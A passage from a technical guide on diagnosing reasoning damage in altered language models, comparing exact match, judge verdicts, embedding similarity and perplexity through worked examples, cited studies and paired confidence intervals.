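Models trained to be wrong therefore matched the correct answers about as closely as the original models had, and some matched them more closely. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest, started at 62% and reached at least 75%, perhaps because fine-tuning brought its style closer to that of the references. Anyone tracking only similarity would have concluded that the training did no harm.

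Embedding similarity did detect when answers lost the topic. When all the training answers were irrelevant, similarity fell to about the level that Liu and Shu found for unrelated comments with the same embedding model. It also detected badly garbled text. Scaria and colleagues trained some models on answers with reversed letters, then reversed the outputs back before scoring them. With a quarter of the answers reversed, similarity was only 9%. Reversing the word order instead left it at 68%, even though fewer than a fifth of the responses were grammatical. So similarity can stay fairly high when the right words appear in a poor order.

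The experiment used ordinary questions and answers, without reasoning traces. Its main result probably applies to traces too, because a single wrong step changes less of the text than a counterfactual answer does.

The joined score is still useful here. If it drops to the floor, the model has drifted off topic or lost the ability to write coherent text, and you can detect this without parsing the response. The average can hide such failures when they are rare. If a tenth of the responses fall from 0.78 to 0.10 and the rest stay the same, the average only falls to 0.71. Counting the responses near the floor makes these failures easier to see, and those responses are the ones to read first.

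### Digits, negations and other routes

Mathematical reasoning depends on details that embedding models represent poorly. Deng and colleagues gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two possible answers, one stating a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With four-digit numbers, the average was exactly 50%.

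In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested whether similarity follows the size of physical measurements. Across 24 models, the closer of two quantities to a third got the higher similarity 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two of the most downloaded models placed 2.5 metres nearer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. Newer or larger models aren't reliably better, as mpnet scored 72% and the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 69%. Learning new weights for the parts of each vector improved the average by less than 2 points, so the cosine formula isn't the main cause of the errors.

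Negation causes similar trouble. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. The negation's scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. On a larger set of sentences, very close paraphrases scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases, so the models do detect negation to some extent. But a trace that wrongly states that a number is not divisible by 3 would lose very little similarity. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports the same weakness in graded answers, where a reference answer closely resembled its own negation.

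A valid solution can score too low if it takes a different route from the reference. In the pencil example, handing out 19 pencils uses one full box and 7 pencils from a second, which leaves two full boxes and 5 pencils, or 29 pencils. This reasoning is correct, but it shares fewer words and numbers with the usual solution than response E does, so it could easily score lower than E. Comparing each response with several sound solutions and keeping the highest similarity reduces this risk. The floor then has to be the highest similarity to the same number of mismatched solutions, because the maximum tends to rise as solutions are added.

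### Comparing reasoning step by step

Averaging over a whole trace hides individual errors, so some researchers compare steps instead. *Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Alignment Score for this purpose. The score is sometimes grouped with embedding similarity, but it relies on a classifier that estimates, for every pair of steps in a chain, the probability that one step implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The entropy of these three probabilities measures how uncertain the classifier is. The score compares the pattern of entropies in the model's chain with the pattern in a human-written chain, and identical patterns score 100.

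A serious weakness of this design is that entropy doesn't depend on which of the three relations is most likely. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.57 bits whether the 90% stands for implication or for contradiction. A chain of steps that contradict one another could therefore get a perfect score against a sound reference.

The published scores also separate strong and weak models poorly. On science questions with two-step chains, GPT-4 scored 74.84 and GPT-Neo-2.7B scored 71.62, although GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K was 94.8% and GPT-Neo-2.7B's was 1.29%. On one-step and three-step chains, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between the score and GSM8K accuracy, but they calculated it from only seven models.

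They do use embeddings to look for changes of topic, recording one whenever the cosine similarity between two consecutive steps is below 0.5. On three-step chains, the recorded rate was 72% for GPT-4 and 2% for GPT-Neo. This is probably because GPT-4's steps introduced new information while GPT-Neo's stayed close to what it had already written. GPT-4 is unlikely to have left the topic that often. Comparing each step with the problem or the reference solution would be a fairer test of drift.

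In *ReScorer*, a 2024 Amazon paper, Mohta, de Silva and colleagues cite earlier evidence that embedding-based methods can give right and wrong reasons similar scores. They also ran their own test on explanations of whether a product falls under a rule, creating bad explanations by swapping in ones written for other products. They scored the explanations with ROSCOE, a set of 14 automatic metrics, several based on embeddings. The average of the 14 had almost no relation to whether an explanation was good (0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while an LLM judge reached 0.55.

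A weighted combination of the same metrics, trained on labelled examples, reached 0.62, so the plain average had lost some useful information. But the combination scored 0.96 when the swapped explanations came from random examples and only 0.29 when they concerned the same rule, so even after training, the metrics were much better at detecting a wrong topic than a wrong reason.

### Scoring the five responses

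Suppose the reference solution to the pencil problem is "Four boxes of 12 hold 4 × 12 = 48 pencils. The teacher hands out 19, so 48 − 19 = 29 remain. Answer: 29." The table gives the ranking to expect from the findings above, though the exact order would vary between embedding models.

| Response | Trace | Final answer | Joined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound work, "Answer: 29" | High | Identical | High |
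| B: sound work, "twenty-nine" in a sentence | High | Lower | High |
| C: a loop until the budget runs out | Low | None | Low |
| D: nonsense, then "Answer: 29" | Medium | Identical | Medium |
| E: one wrong product, "Answer: 27" | High | High | High |

A, B and E would score highest, in no reliable order. E scores high because it follows the reference almost phrase by phrase and differs from a correct solution in only four numbers, 46 twice and 27 twice. D makes no sense, but it mentions the same boxes and pencils and several of the same numbers, so it should score well above the floor. Even C may score slightly above it, since its repeated phrase is about counting boxes.

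The answer score would probably place E's wrong "Answer: 27" above B's correct "So twenty-nine pencils are left", because E shares the reference's wording and all but one of its characters. Exact match is the better test for numerical answers, and comparing answers by embedding makes sense only when the answers are sentences.

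## Measuring perplexity token by token

A single wrong digit barely changes a text's embedding, but it can sharply lower the probability that a language model gives to that part of the text. Perplexity summarises these probabilities. It takes little compute, because one pass over a finished text gives the probability of every token. Interpreting it is harder, because researchers use the name for three different quantities and a low value can come from sound reasoning or from endless repetition.

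### From probabilities to perplexity

For a response of *N* tokens *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ to a problem *x*, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *x*, *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *p* is the probability of each token given the problem and all earlier tokens. The average doesn't include the problem's tokens.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the four tokens of a text. Their negative log-probabilities are 0.105, 0.223, 0.693 and 2.303, which average 0.831, so the perplexity is exp(0.831), or about 2.3. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens at each step. The least probable token contributes more than two-thirds of the total negative log-probability.

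A token's negative log-probability is also called its loss, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A loss of 0.3 nats corresponds to a probability of 0.74, and a loss of 4 nats to 0.018. Changes are easier to compare in nats, because a rise of 0.1 nats in the average loss always multiplies perplexity by about 1.1.

The pooled perplexity of many responses is the exponential of their total loss divided by their total number of tokens. Averaging the perplexities of individual responses instead gives the worst responses too much weight. For example, two equally long responses with average losses of 1 and 3 nats per token have perplexities of 2.7 and 20.1. The average of these is 11.4, while the pooled perplexity is 7.4.

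### Three quantities with one name

| Model that supplies the probabilities | Text | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model | Its own response | How confident was the model in what it wrote? |
| An unaltered scorer, such as the baseline | The altered model's response | How predictable is the response for an undamaged model? |
| The altered model | A fixed reference solution | How well does the model still predict sound reasoning? |

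The first quantity is the easiest to collect because generation software can usually return the probabilities along with the text. But it depends on the decoding settings, and greedy decoding tends to give lower values than sampling. The baseline and the altered model also write different texts, so a lower value may only mean that the altered model wrote something easier to predict.

The second quantity uses the same scorer for both models' responses, so differences in confidence between the two models don't affect it. It still depends on style, since an unusual but valid solution will have a higher perplexity than a conventional one.

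The third approach keeps the text fixed and changes only the model. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, used it to measure the effects of pruning, quantization and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). They used a fixed set of 64 problems with reference completions for each of three skills (mathematics, programming and question answering). They averaged the loss over the completion tokens and reported how much it changed from before the intervention.

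For a before-and-after comparison, this change should be reported first, in nats per token. The second quantity is a useful addition because it measures the altered model's own output. The first quantity should appear only alongside a count of looping responses.

With a fixed reference, the model always continues from correct text and never from its own mistakes, so it may predict every step of a solution that it could not have produced. Cheng and colleagues compared distilled models with quantized ones on question answering. The distilled models had a lower loss in three of four comparisons and an equal loss in the fourth. When the models generated answers, the distilled ones had more exact matches in three comparisons and fewer in one, and they did no better than before distillation.

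Part of the problem was that the models no longer stopped properly. Adding an end marker to the training examples fixed this and raised the exact-match score of a distilled Gemma model, but loss and exact match still gave conflicting results for a Pythia model. A reference solution should therefore include the end marker, and the loss on that marker is worth recording separately.

Perplexity averages the loss over tokens, so values from different tokenizers are not comparable. Suppose two models give a solution the same total loss of 120 nats. If one tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the perplexities are exp(1.2) = 3.3 and exp(0.8) = 2.2, even though both models assign the text the same probability. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Most alterations don't change the tokenizer, so the problem mainly affects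 comparisons between model families. It doesn't affect the second quantity, because one scorer splits every response in the same way.

### Separate averages for trace and answer

As with embeddings, a long trace dominates a joint average. Suppose a reference solution has 200 trace tokens with an average loss of 0.3 nats and 5 answer tokens with an average loss of 4.0:

(200 × 0.3 + 5 × 4.0) / 205 = 0.39, and exp(0.39) ≈ 1.48

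The trace alone has a perplexity of 1.35 and the answer alone about 55. The overall perplexity of 1.48 barely reflects the low probability the model assigns to the answer tokens. With a trace of 2,000 tokens, the overall perplexity would be 1.36.

The answer can be split further into the marker and the value. If the first token of "Answer:" has a loss of 18 nats and the other four tokens have 0.5 each, the average is still 4.0. In that case the model has trouble with the format, because it predicts the number well once the marker is in place. If most of the loss falls on the digits, the model is failing to copy the result from the trace to the answer line. A low loss on the digits is weaker evidence, since the model only has to copy the result from the reference trace.

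The two averages can move in opposite directions. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, found this when they made a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forget how to solve certain kinds of competition problem. They used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the chosen solutions less probable. One version changed all the weights, and the other changed only 96 of the 112 weight matrices in the attention layers. The table gives the average change in log-probability per token, so a negative number means the text became less probable.

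| Version | Worked solution | Final answer | Problems solved (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | 45 |
| Selected attention weights | −0.0117 | +0.078 | 37 |
| All weights | −0.143 | +0.975 | 22 |

Changing all the weights raised perplexity on the worked solutions by about 15% and lowered it on the final answers by about 62%. Scoring only the answer tokens would have suggested that the model had improved, although it solved half as many problems. In the milder version, the model failed eight problems it had previously solved. For all eight, the worked solution became less probable, while the final answer's probability stayed the same or rose.

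Gradient ascent is meant to make the solutions less probable, so a rise in their perplexity is expected. In the milder version, perplexity on the solutions rose by only 1.2%, yet the model lost eight of its 45 correct answers. A small change in perplexity therefore does not show that reasoning is intact.

### Evidence that perplexity detects damage

Severe damage is easy to see in perplexity. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched each of 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would disable it, and found sets of 3 to 45 neurons. Masking a single neuron, which means setting its output to zero, had little effect, but masking the whole set greatly raised perplexity. In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons raised perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. The smallest increase was in Qwen2.5-32B, from 7.40 to 101.

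Assigning equal probability to every token gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, about 256,000 for Gemma. The damaged Gemma model's perplexity was far higher, so it must have assigned almost all its probability to wrong tokens.

Qin and colleagues chose the neurons by how much masking them raised perplexity, so their method selected for a large increase. The benchmark results are more independent evidence. After masking, three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including two in mathematics. But damage this severe would also be obvious from reading a few responses.

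Small increases in perplexity are harder to interpret than large ones. Masking all four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 17.9 to about 1.6 million, while masking three or fewer raised it to at most 24.9. An increase to 24.9 could reflect anything from a slight loss of fluency to a serious loss of reasoning, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles can't distinguish between them. Before any masking, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning had a perplexity of 34.6 on these articles, compared with 9.75 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Worked solutions are therefore a better reference text than general prose.

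Perplexity also gives some information about whether a particular trace is valid. In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected responses from a Qwen model during reinforcement learning and kept those with correct final answers. Another Qwen model judged whether the reasoning was valid. The first model's average perplexity on its own output was lower when the judge accepted the reasoning, on easy, medium and hard problems. Exact match would have scored all these responses the same, since their final answers were correct.

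Entropy separated the two groups better than perplexity, which uses only the probability of the token the model wrote. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens. The groups still overlap. In the examples that Zhan and colleagues published, one trace that the judge rejected had an entropy of 0.27, while an accepted trace for a different problem had 0.30, so no single threshold would classify both correctly.

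Part of the difference may also come from style. On medium problems, responses with program code had twice the entropy of those without (0.14 vs. 0.07), and the judge accepted their reasoning less often (54.5% vs. 64.7%). An altered model that starts adding code to its solutions could therefore have higher entropy for reasons unrelated to damage.

Cui, He and colleagues (2025) reported a much stronger relationship in an earlier study, *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models worked examples to imitate, with steps removed at random, and measured the perplexity of the generated solutions and the accuracy of the answers for each version of the prompt. On three kinds of mathematics exercise, the correlations between perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.69 to −0.997, so prompts that led to lower perplexity also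 tended to lead to higher accuracy.

Each data point in these correlations is a whole prompt, and the reported p-values imply only seven to ten prompts per task. Llama 3's perplexity also correlated with GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the same prompts, probably because a poor set of examples makes both models perform worse. The result supports using perplexity to compare prompts, but not to identify which individual responses contain bad reasoning.

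### Collapsed responses with ordinary values

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, studied a different kind of collapse, in which a trivial instruction such as "do not use any commas" makes a model's explanations much shorter and less informative. To test whether models give these short responses because full-length text without commas is too improbable, they had each model answer freely and then rewrite its answer to obey the instruction. They measured how probable the text was using the model's own base version, from before it was trained to follow instructions.

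| Model | No constraint | Collapsed response | Rewritten response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Qwen's collapsed responses kept only 13% of the original length and its rewritten ones kept 59%, but their perplexities were close, at 5.6 and 5.1. The collapsed text was slightly less probable, so a tendency to generate probable text does not explain why Qwen produced it. The same holds for Llama. Mistral's collapsed responses were more probable than its rewritten ones, so this tendency may partly explain them.

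The scorer's perplexities did not reliably separate responses that had lost most of their content from those that had kept more. Both constrained versions had higher perplexities than the unconstrained one, probably because their wording was unusual. The comparison used only 20 pairs of prompts and constraints per model, so a difference as small as that between 5.6 and 5.1 could be due to chance. The prompts asked for explanations and advice, so the evidence about mathematical reasoning is indirect.

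### Why loops have low perplexity

A very low perplexity can be a sign of collapse. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) drew wide attention to how decoding methods that favour the most probable text often produce bland and repetitive writing. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) tested how repetition reinforces itself by repeating a sentence up to 100 times, giving the result to a model and measuring the average token probability in each copy. In most cases, a single earlier copy was enough to make another more probable.

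Reasoning models behave the same way. In *Circular Reasoning*, the entropy of a 14-billion-parameter model dropped towards zero as soon as it entered a loop. Pipis and colleagues describe a more gradual change, in which the probabilities look fairly normal at first and the model becomes more confident with each repetition.

They reproduced this build-up in a small model trained to find paths through a graph. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. A few repetitive documents in a language model's training data might have a similar effect.

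Loops can also begin before the wording repeats. *Circular Reasoning* reports that models often return to the same ideas in different words before they start repeating their own text. During this phase they use more words such as "But" and "Wait", where the next token is hard to predict. Perplexity may therefore look normal or even rise just before it falls.

Loops can greatly lower average perplexity. Suppose a response has 500 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 0.4 nats, followed by 7,500 tokens of a loop with an average loss of 0.01. Its perplexity is exp(275 / 8,000), or about 1.03. A sound response with a loss of 0.4 throughout has a perplexity of 1.49. If an alteration makes more responses loop, average perplexity can fall, which can look like an improvement.

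An unaltered scorer doesn't solve this problem, because almost any language model can easily predict the later copies. Computing perplexity over windows of, say, 100 tokens helps, as does excluding from the average any response that the loop count has already flagged. A long run of windows with perplexity near 1 suggests a loop, although a model copying out a table could produce the same pattern.

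### Why fluent errors look normal

A wrong number raises the loss on only a token or two, so it barely changes the perplexity of a long trace. If a 400-token trace has an average loss of 0.3 nats per token, except for one wrong number with a loss of 5 nats, its perplexity rises from 1.35 to 1.37. The rest of the trace follows from the mistake, so a later step that uses the wrong number, such as "46 − 19 = 27", is as predictable as any other correct subtraction.

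Even the wrong number may not have high perplexity when the model scores its own output. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, and a model that has become worse at multiplication can assign high probability to a wrong product.

Looking at the tokens with the highest losses under an unaltered scorer works better than looking at the average loss. These will also include many harmless tokens, such as the first word of a sentence that could have begun in several ways. Checking only numbers and operators shortens the list.

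### Scoring the five responses

The table gives the values to expect for the pencil problem. They would vary between models, and responses this short give noisy averages.

| Response | Writer's perplexity on its own trace | Unaltered scorer, trace | Unaltered scorer, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound work, "Answer: 29" | Low | Low | Low |
| B: sound work, "twenty-nine" in a sentence | Low | Low | Medium |
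| C: a loop until the budget runs out | Very low | Very low | None |
| D: nonsense, then "Answer: 29" | Hard to predict | High | Hard to predict |
| E: one wrong product, "Answer: 27" | Low | Low, except at "46" | Low |

An unaltered scorer should detect D most easily, since "12 − 4 = 19" is improbable for any model that can subtract. D's answer, 29, is harder to predict because it doesn't follow from the trace, but a good scorer may work it out from the problem. E's wrong answer has a low perplexity because the trace has already stated 27. The answer score therefore mostly reflects how well the answer fits the text before it, even when the answer is wrong.

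B's ending has a higher perplexity than A's because the prompt asked for an "Answer:" line. This difference would disappear if the ending were averaged together with the rest of a longer response.

The third quantity describes the model that wrote a response, so it is not in the table. On the reference solution to the pencil problem, a model that regularly writes responses like B should predict the trace well but give a low probability to "Answer:". A model that regularly makes E's mistake should have its largest loss at "48", just after "4 × 12 =". A model that writes loops like C may still score well, because it is predicting the next token of a reference text that does not loop.

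## Reading the four signals together

Exact match doesn't measure the reasoning, fluent text can mislead a judge, and a wrong number barely changes embedding similarity or perplexity. Because these weaknesses differ, a reader can use the four measurements together to narrow a bad score down to a cause that would not be clear from any one of them.

### The decision procedure

The procedure starts after both models have answered the same problems with enough tokens and a script has counted the loops and missing traces.

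1. Measure every signal on both models and work with the changes, problem by problem. An altered model that scores 60% may have lost 30 points or none.
2. Compare strict exact match with recovered accuracy. If the strict score fell much further, the difference points to answer failure. If both fell together, a more tolerant extractor won't explain the loss.
3. Check the share of traces that the judge rates as sound, even if accuracy has held up. A fall here suggests that the reasoning has deteriorated, whatever happened to the answers.
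4. If it has, use embedding similarity and perplexity to find out what kind of breakdown it is. When both get much worse, the model has probably lost the topic or the ability to write coherent text. When neither moves much, it is writing fluent solutions that don't work.

The gap between the two answer scores comes first because it is easy to measure and shows how much of the loss is left to explain. Similarity and perplexity come last because wrong reasoning can still score well on both.

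The figures in this table are invented. The first three columns are percentages of all responses, and the perplexity column shows each model's perplexity on a fixed set of reference solutions.

| Model | Strict exact match | Recovered accuracy | Traces judged sound | Similarity | Perplexity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 82 | 84 | 0.86 | 2.1 | – |
| P | 30 | 78 | 82 | 0.85 | 2.2 | Answer failure |
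| Q | 30 | 33 | 25 | 0.62 | 9.0 | Gross collapse |
| R | 78 | 80 | 40 | 0.80 | 2.4 | Answers survive, reasoning does not |
| S | 30 | 32 | 30 | 0.84 | 2.3 | Fluent but wrong reasoning |

P, Q and S have the same strict score, so a leaderboard would treat them as equally damaged and R as nearly intact.

**Model P.** The deciding signal here is the gap between recovered accuracy and strict exact match, which grew from 2 points to 48 because strict exact match fell by 50 points and recovered accuracy by only 4. The judge rated only 18% of P's traces unsound, so even if all of those belonged to rescued answers, at least 30 of the 48 points would still have sound reasoning behind them.

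In a related failure, the reasoning supports the right conclusion but the reported answer is wrong. *PetriBench* calls this category "Answer Emission" in its analysis of 2,960 wrong answers. Every extractor returns the wrong answer, so both answer scores fall, with no gap between them, while the judge score holds. A lenient judge, or correct answers that both extractors missed, would produce the same pattern. Comparing the result reached in each trace with the answer reported after it helps to separate these explanations.

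**Model Q.** Recovered accuracy and the judge scores show that Q's reasoning has failed, and perplexity and embedding similarity show that the failure is severe. Perplexity on the reference solutions rose by 1.46 nats per token, compared with 0.05 for P. Embedding similarity fell by 0.24. If Q's similarity floor, its score against solutions to other problems, is 0.58, then the baseline was only 0.28 above the floor, and Q's text now has little to do with the problem it was given.

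*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small quantized models, found that perplexity clearly identified the unusable ones. Among the usable models, perplexity rose along a similar curve whether or not they had lost the ability to define rare words, so it did not show which ability was damaged.

Only the judge score reveals Model R's failure. Both answer scores fell by 2 points, similarity fell by 0.06 and perplexity rose by 0.13 nats per token. Most release tests would pass a model with these changes. But 78% of R's responses earn strict credit and only 40% of its traces are sound, so at least 38 of those 78 points, or 49%, are correct answers with unsound traces. For the baseline, the figure is at most 16 of 80, or 20%.

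*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) uses this kind of conditional figure for models with compressed key-value caches. It also reports correct answers with faulty reasoning as a share of all responses, but that share can be low simply because the model gets few answers right. R's diagnosis depends on one signal, and a model that had only stopped writing out its steps could produce the same row, so people should check the judge on a sample of R's own traces.

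**Model S.** S looks like Q in the first three columns. Similarity and perplexity separate them, because S still writes about the right problem and predicts sound solutions well. Those two signals alone would suggest that S was unharmed, so the diagnosis depends on the judge scores and recovered accuracy.

Real evaluations contain similar disagreements. *Pass or Fail?* (2026) tested models on Greek school examinations and scored their answers with a judge and with BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their tokens. One completely wrong mathematics answer got 0.70 from BERTScore and 0 from the judge. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial tasks, perplexity ranked the compression methods correctly for classification but not for numerical questions. Models quantized with GPTQ had better perplexity on Wikipedia text than those quantized with AWQ, but answered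 numerical questions less accurately. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) likewise found that perplexity follows accuracy on tasks that depend on fluency but does not follow accuracy on reasoning tasks.

### Deciding what counts as a change

The invented models were easy to sort because their signals changed either a lot or hardly at all. With real models, the first threshold for each signal comes from how much its results differ between two runs of the baseline.

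Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, built an evaluation around this comparison. An unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and a judge rated every response from 1 to 7. The second set averaged 0.05 points lower than the first, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08, so there was no clear difference between the judge's scores for the two sets. Individual results were much less stable, and on 40 hard problems in mathematics and programming, the two answers were both right or both wrong on only 31.

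Each faster version of the model then answered the same prompts once, and Kaplan subtracted the average of the two baseline ratings from each version's rating. Averaging two baseline runs halves the random variation that the baseline contributes to the comparison.

A small test might miss a large loss, so a difference that could be zero does not prove that nothing changed. Kaplan therefore decided in advance that differences under 0.3 points didn't matter, and counted a version as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for its difference lay between −0.3 and +0.3. A 4-bit version passed, but a 3-bit version failed and lost 1.1 points on multi-step mathematics.

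The same rule works for each signal in the table. An evaluator might decide beforehand that the smallest change that matters is 5 points in accuracy or in the share of sound traces. The signal has changed if its interval lies entirely beyond that margin, and is effectively unchanged if the interval lies entirely within it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive and the evaluator needs more problems. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of problems, so halving its width takes four times as many.

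Two baseline runs have the same style, so comparing them can't show whether the judge is harsher on the altered model's style. Kaplan also included two versions with known damage, which skip some of the model's later layers. Earlier tests had put their losses at 0.59 and 1.05 points. The judge ranked them correctly, but both losses were about twice as large, partly because the new test included harder problems. Evaluators can make simpler controls by editing baseline responses. Removing the "Answer:" lines should reproduce P's pattern in the first three columns, and inserting a wrong step should lower the judge score while barely affecting similarity.

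For similarity, the second threshold is each model's own floor, which comes from shuffling the reference solutions among the problems.

Even a large fall in similarity can be harmless. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) compared different solutions to the same competition problems and asked a judge whether each pair used the same mathematical approach. On average, pairs with the same approach were 0.436 more similar than pairs with different approaches. That difference is much larger than Q's fall of 0.24, although it is exaggerated because the comparison used only the most and least similar thirds of the pairs. A drop in similarity is therefore evidence of collapse only if the judge also finds the reasoning unsound.

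Perplexity on a fixed text hardly varies between runs because the model generates nothing, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. It can also help to shuffle the problems so that each reference solution follows the wrong one. If a model predicts the solutions about as well after the wrong problems as after the right ones, it is making little use of the problems.

Some researchers require two signals to cross their thresholds together. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), which disables neurons in models that describe images, counts a collapse as complete only if perplexity jumps and the text also stops matching the image. A similar rule suits Q, where similarity and perplexity should both get much worse, but it would be a mistake for R, where the diagnosis depends on one signal.

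### Putting intervals on the changes

Both models answer the same problems, so the comparison should be paired. This removes much of the uncertainty that comes from some problems being harder than others. Suppose there are *n* problems, and the altered model loses *a* that the baseline got right and gains *b* that the baseline got wrong. The change in accuracy and its standard error are:

change = (*b* − *a*)/*n*

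standard error = √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n*)/*n*

For R's strict score, suppose the test has 500 problems, of which R loses 35 and gains 25. The change is −10/500, or −2 points, and the standard error is √(60 − 0.2)/500, or 1.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −5.0 to +1.0. Treating the two scores as coming from different problems would give a margin of error of 5.0 points instead of 3.0. The 90% interval runs from −4.5 to +0.5, which lies within an equivalence margin of ±5 points, so R's accuracy counts as unchanged under that margin.

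The same formula works for the judge's verdicts. If 230 traces go from sound to unsound and 10 go the other way, the change is −44 points, plus or minus 4.7. That margin doesn't include the judge's errors, which have to be estimated from human labels. The formula also works for the gap if each model gets a 1 on every problem where only the tolerant extractor found the right answer and a 0 on the rest.

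*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half the problems, an unpaired test needs a difference of about 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because a model's answers to the same problem often vary more than its results vary with the choice of problems. On MATH-500, the choice of problems typically contributed less than half as much variation as the differences between answers.

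When there are several runs per problem, or when the signal is a ratio such as pooled perplexity, resampling is easier than using a formula. A program draws 500 problems at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the change. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep all the answers to a problem together, because treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, resampled whole questions for this reason, and cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Mishra resampled both the test problems and the random seeds in the pruning experiments.

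Checking five columns also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five 95% intervals, the probability that at least one misses the true change can be as high as 25%. With 99% intervals, it is at most 5%.

### When a model fails in both ways

A model can lose some reasoning ability and also become worse at presenting answers. When both happen, the overall percentages may fit several explanations. The next table shows two invented models, T and U, that each answered 100 problems.

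| Correct answer | Trace | T | U | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the strict extractor | Sound | 40 | 40 | Success |
| Found by the strict extractor | Unsound | 0 | 0 | Right answer without valid reasoning |
| Found only by the tolerant extractor | Sound | 20 | 0 | Answer failure |
| Found only by the tolerant extractor | Unsound | 0 | 20 | Faulty reasoning and poor delivery, or a wrongly credited answer |
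| Not found | Sound | 0 | 20 | Missed or misreported answer, or a lenient judge |
| Not found | Unsound | 40 | 20 | Reasoning failure |

Models T and U both have a strict score of 40%, recovered accuracy of 60% and sound traces in 60% of their 100 responses. T has 20 clear answer failures and 40 reasoning failures. U has no clear answer failures, because its 20 rescued answers all come with unsound traces. Another 20 of U's responses have sound traces but no correct answer, even after recovery. Repairing the output format could raise both strict scores to 60%, but a third of U's correct answers would then have unsound traces.

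Sorting the responses this way also avoids making the result depend on the order of the tests, as it can when a procedure stops at the first match. A procedure that checks the gap first would label U's 20 rescued answers as answer failures, while one that starts with the judge would label them as reasoning failures. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) found that the order can decide a study's main result. A judge looked for several kinds of failure in twelve models' solutions to mathematics problems, and a program assigned each wrong solution to the first category that fitted. Of 1,546 failures, 50.1% showed evidence for more than one category. Depending on the order of the tests, one category's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

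That category covered solutions that identify a necessary part of the problem but later drop or misuse it. Native speakers of the eleven test languages almost always agreed with the judge on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but hardly at all on whether a failure belonged in this category (0.093). Much of the disagreement came from the judge's instructions. When the same judge received the instructions given to the people, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The procedure for the four signals should therefore record every signal for every response, assign labels only at the end, and allow "both" as a label.

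The baseline's results on the same problems matter too. *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) sorts GSM8K problems by comparing the known answer, the answer to the original prompt and the answer to a shortened one. This separates new failures from problems the model got wrong both times, and shows where shortening the prompt helped. The same sorting works for an altered model, where only the new failures can be damage from the alteration.

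A single new failure is weak evidence, though. In Kaplan's test of faster models, the baseline's two runs disagreed on 9 of 40 hard problems. At that rate, about 56 of 500 problems would go from right to wrong without any alteration, and about as many would go the other way. Running each model several times per problem shows which changes are consistent.

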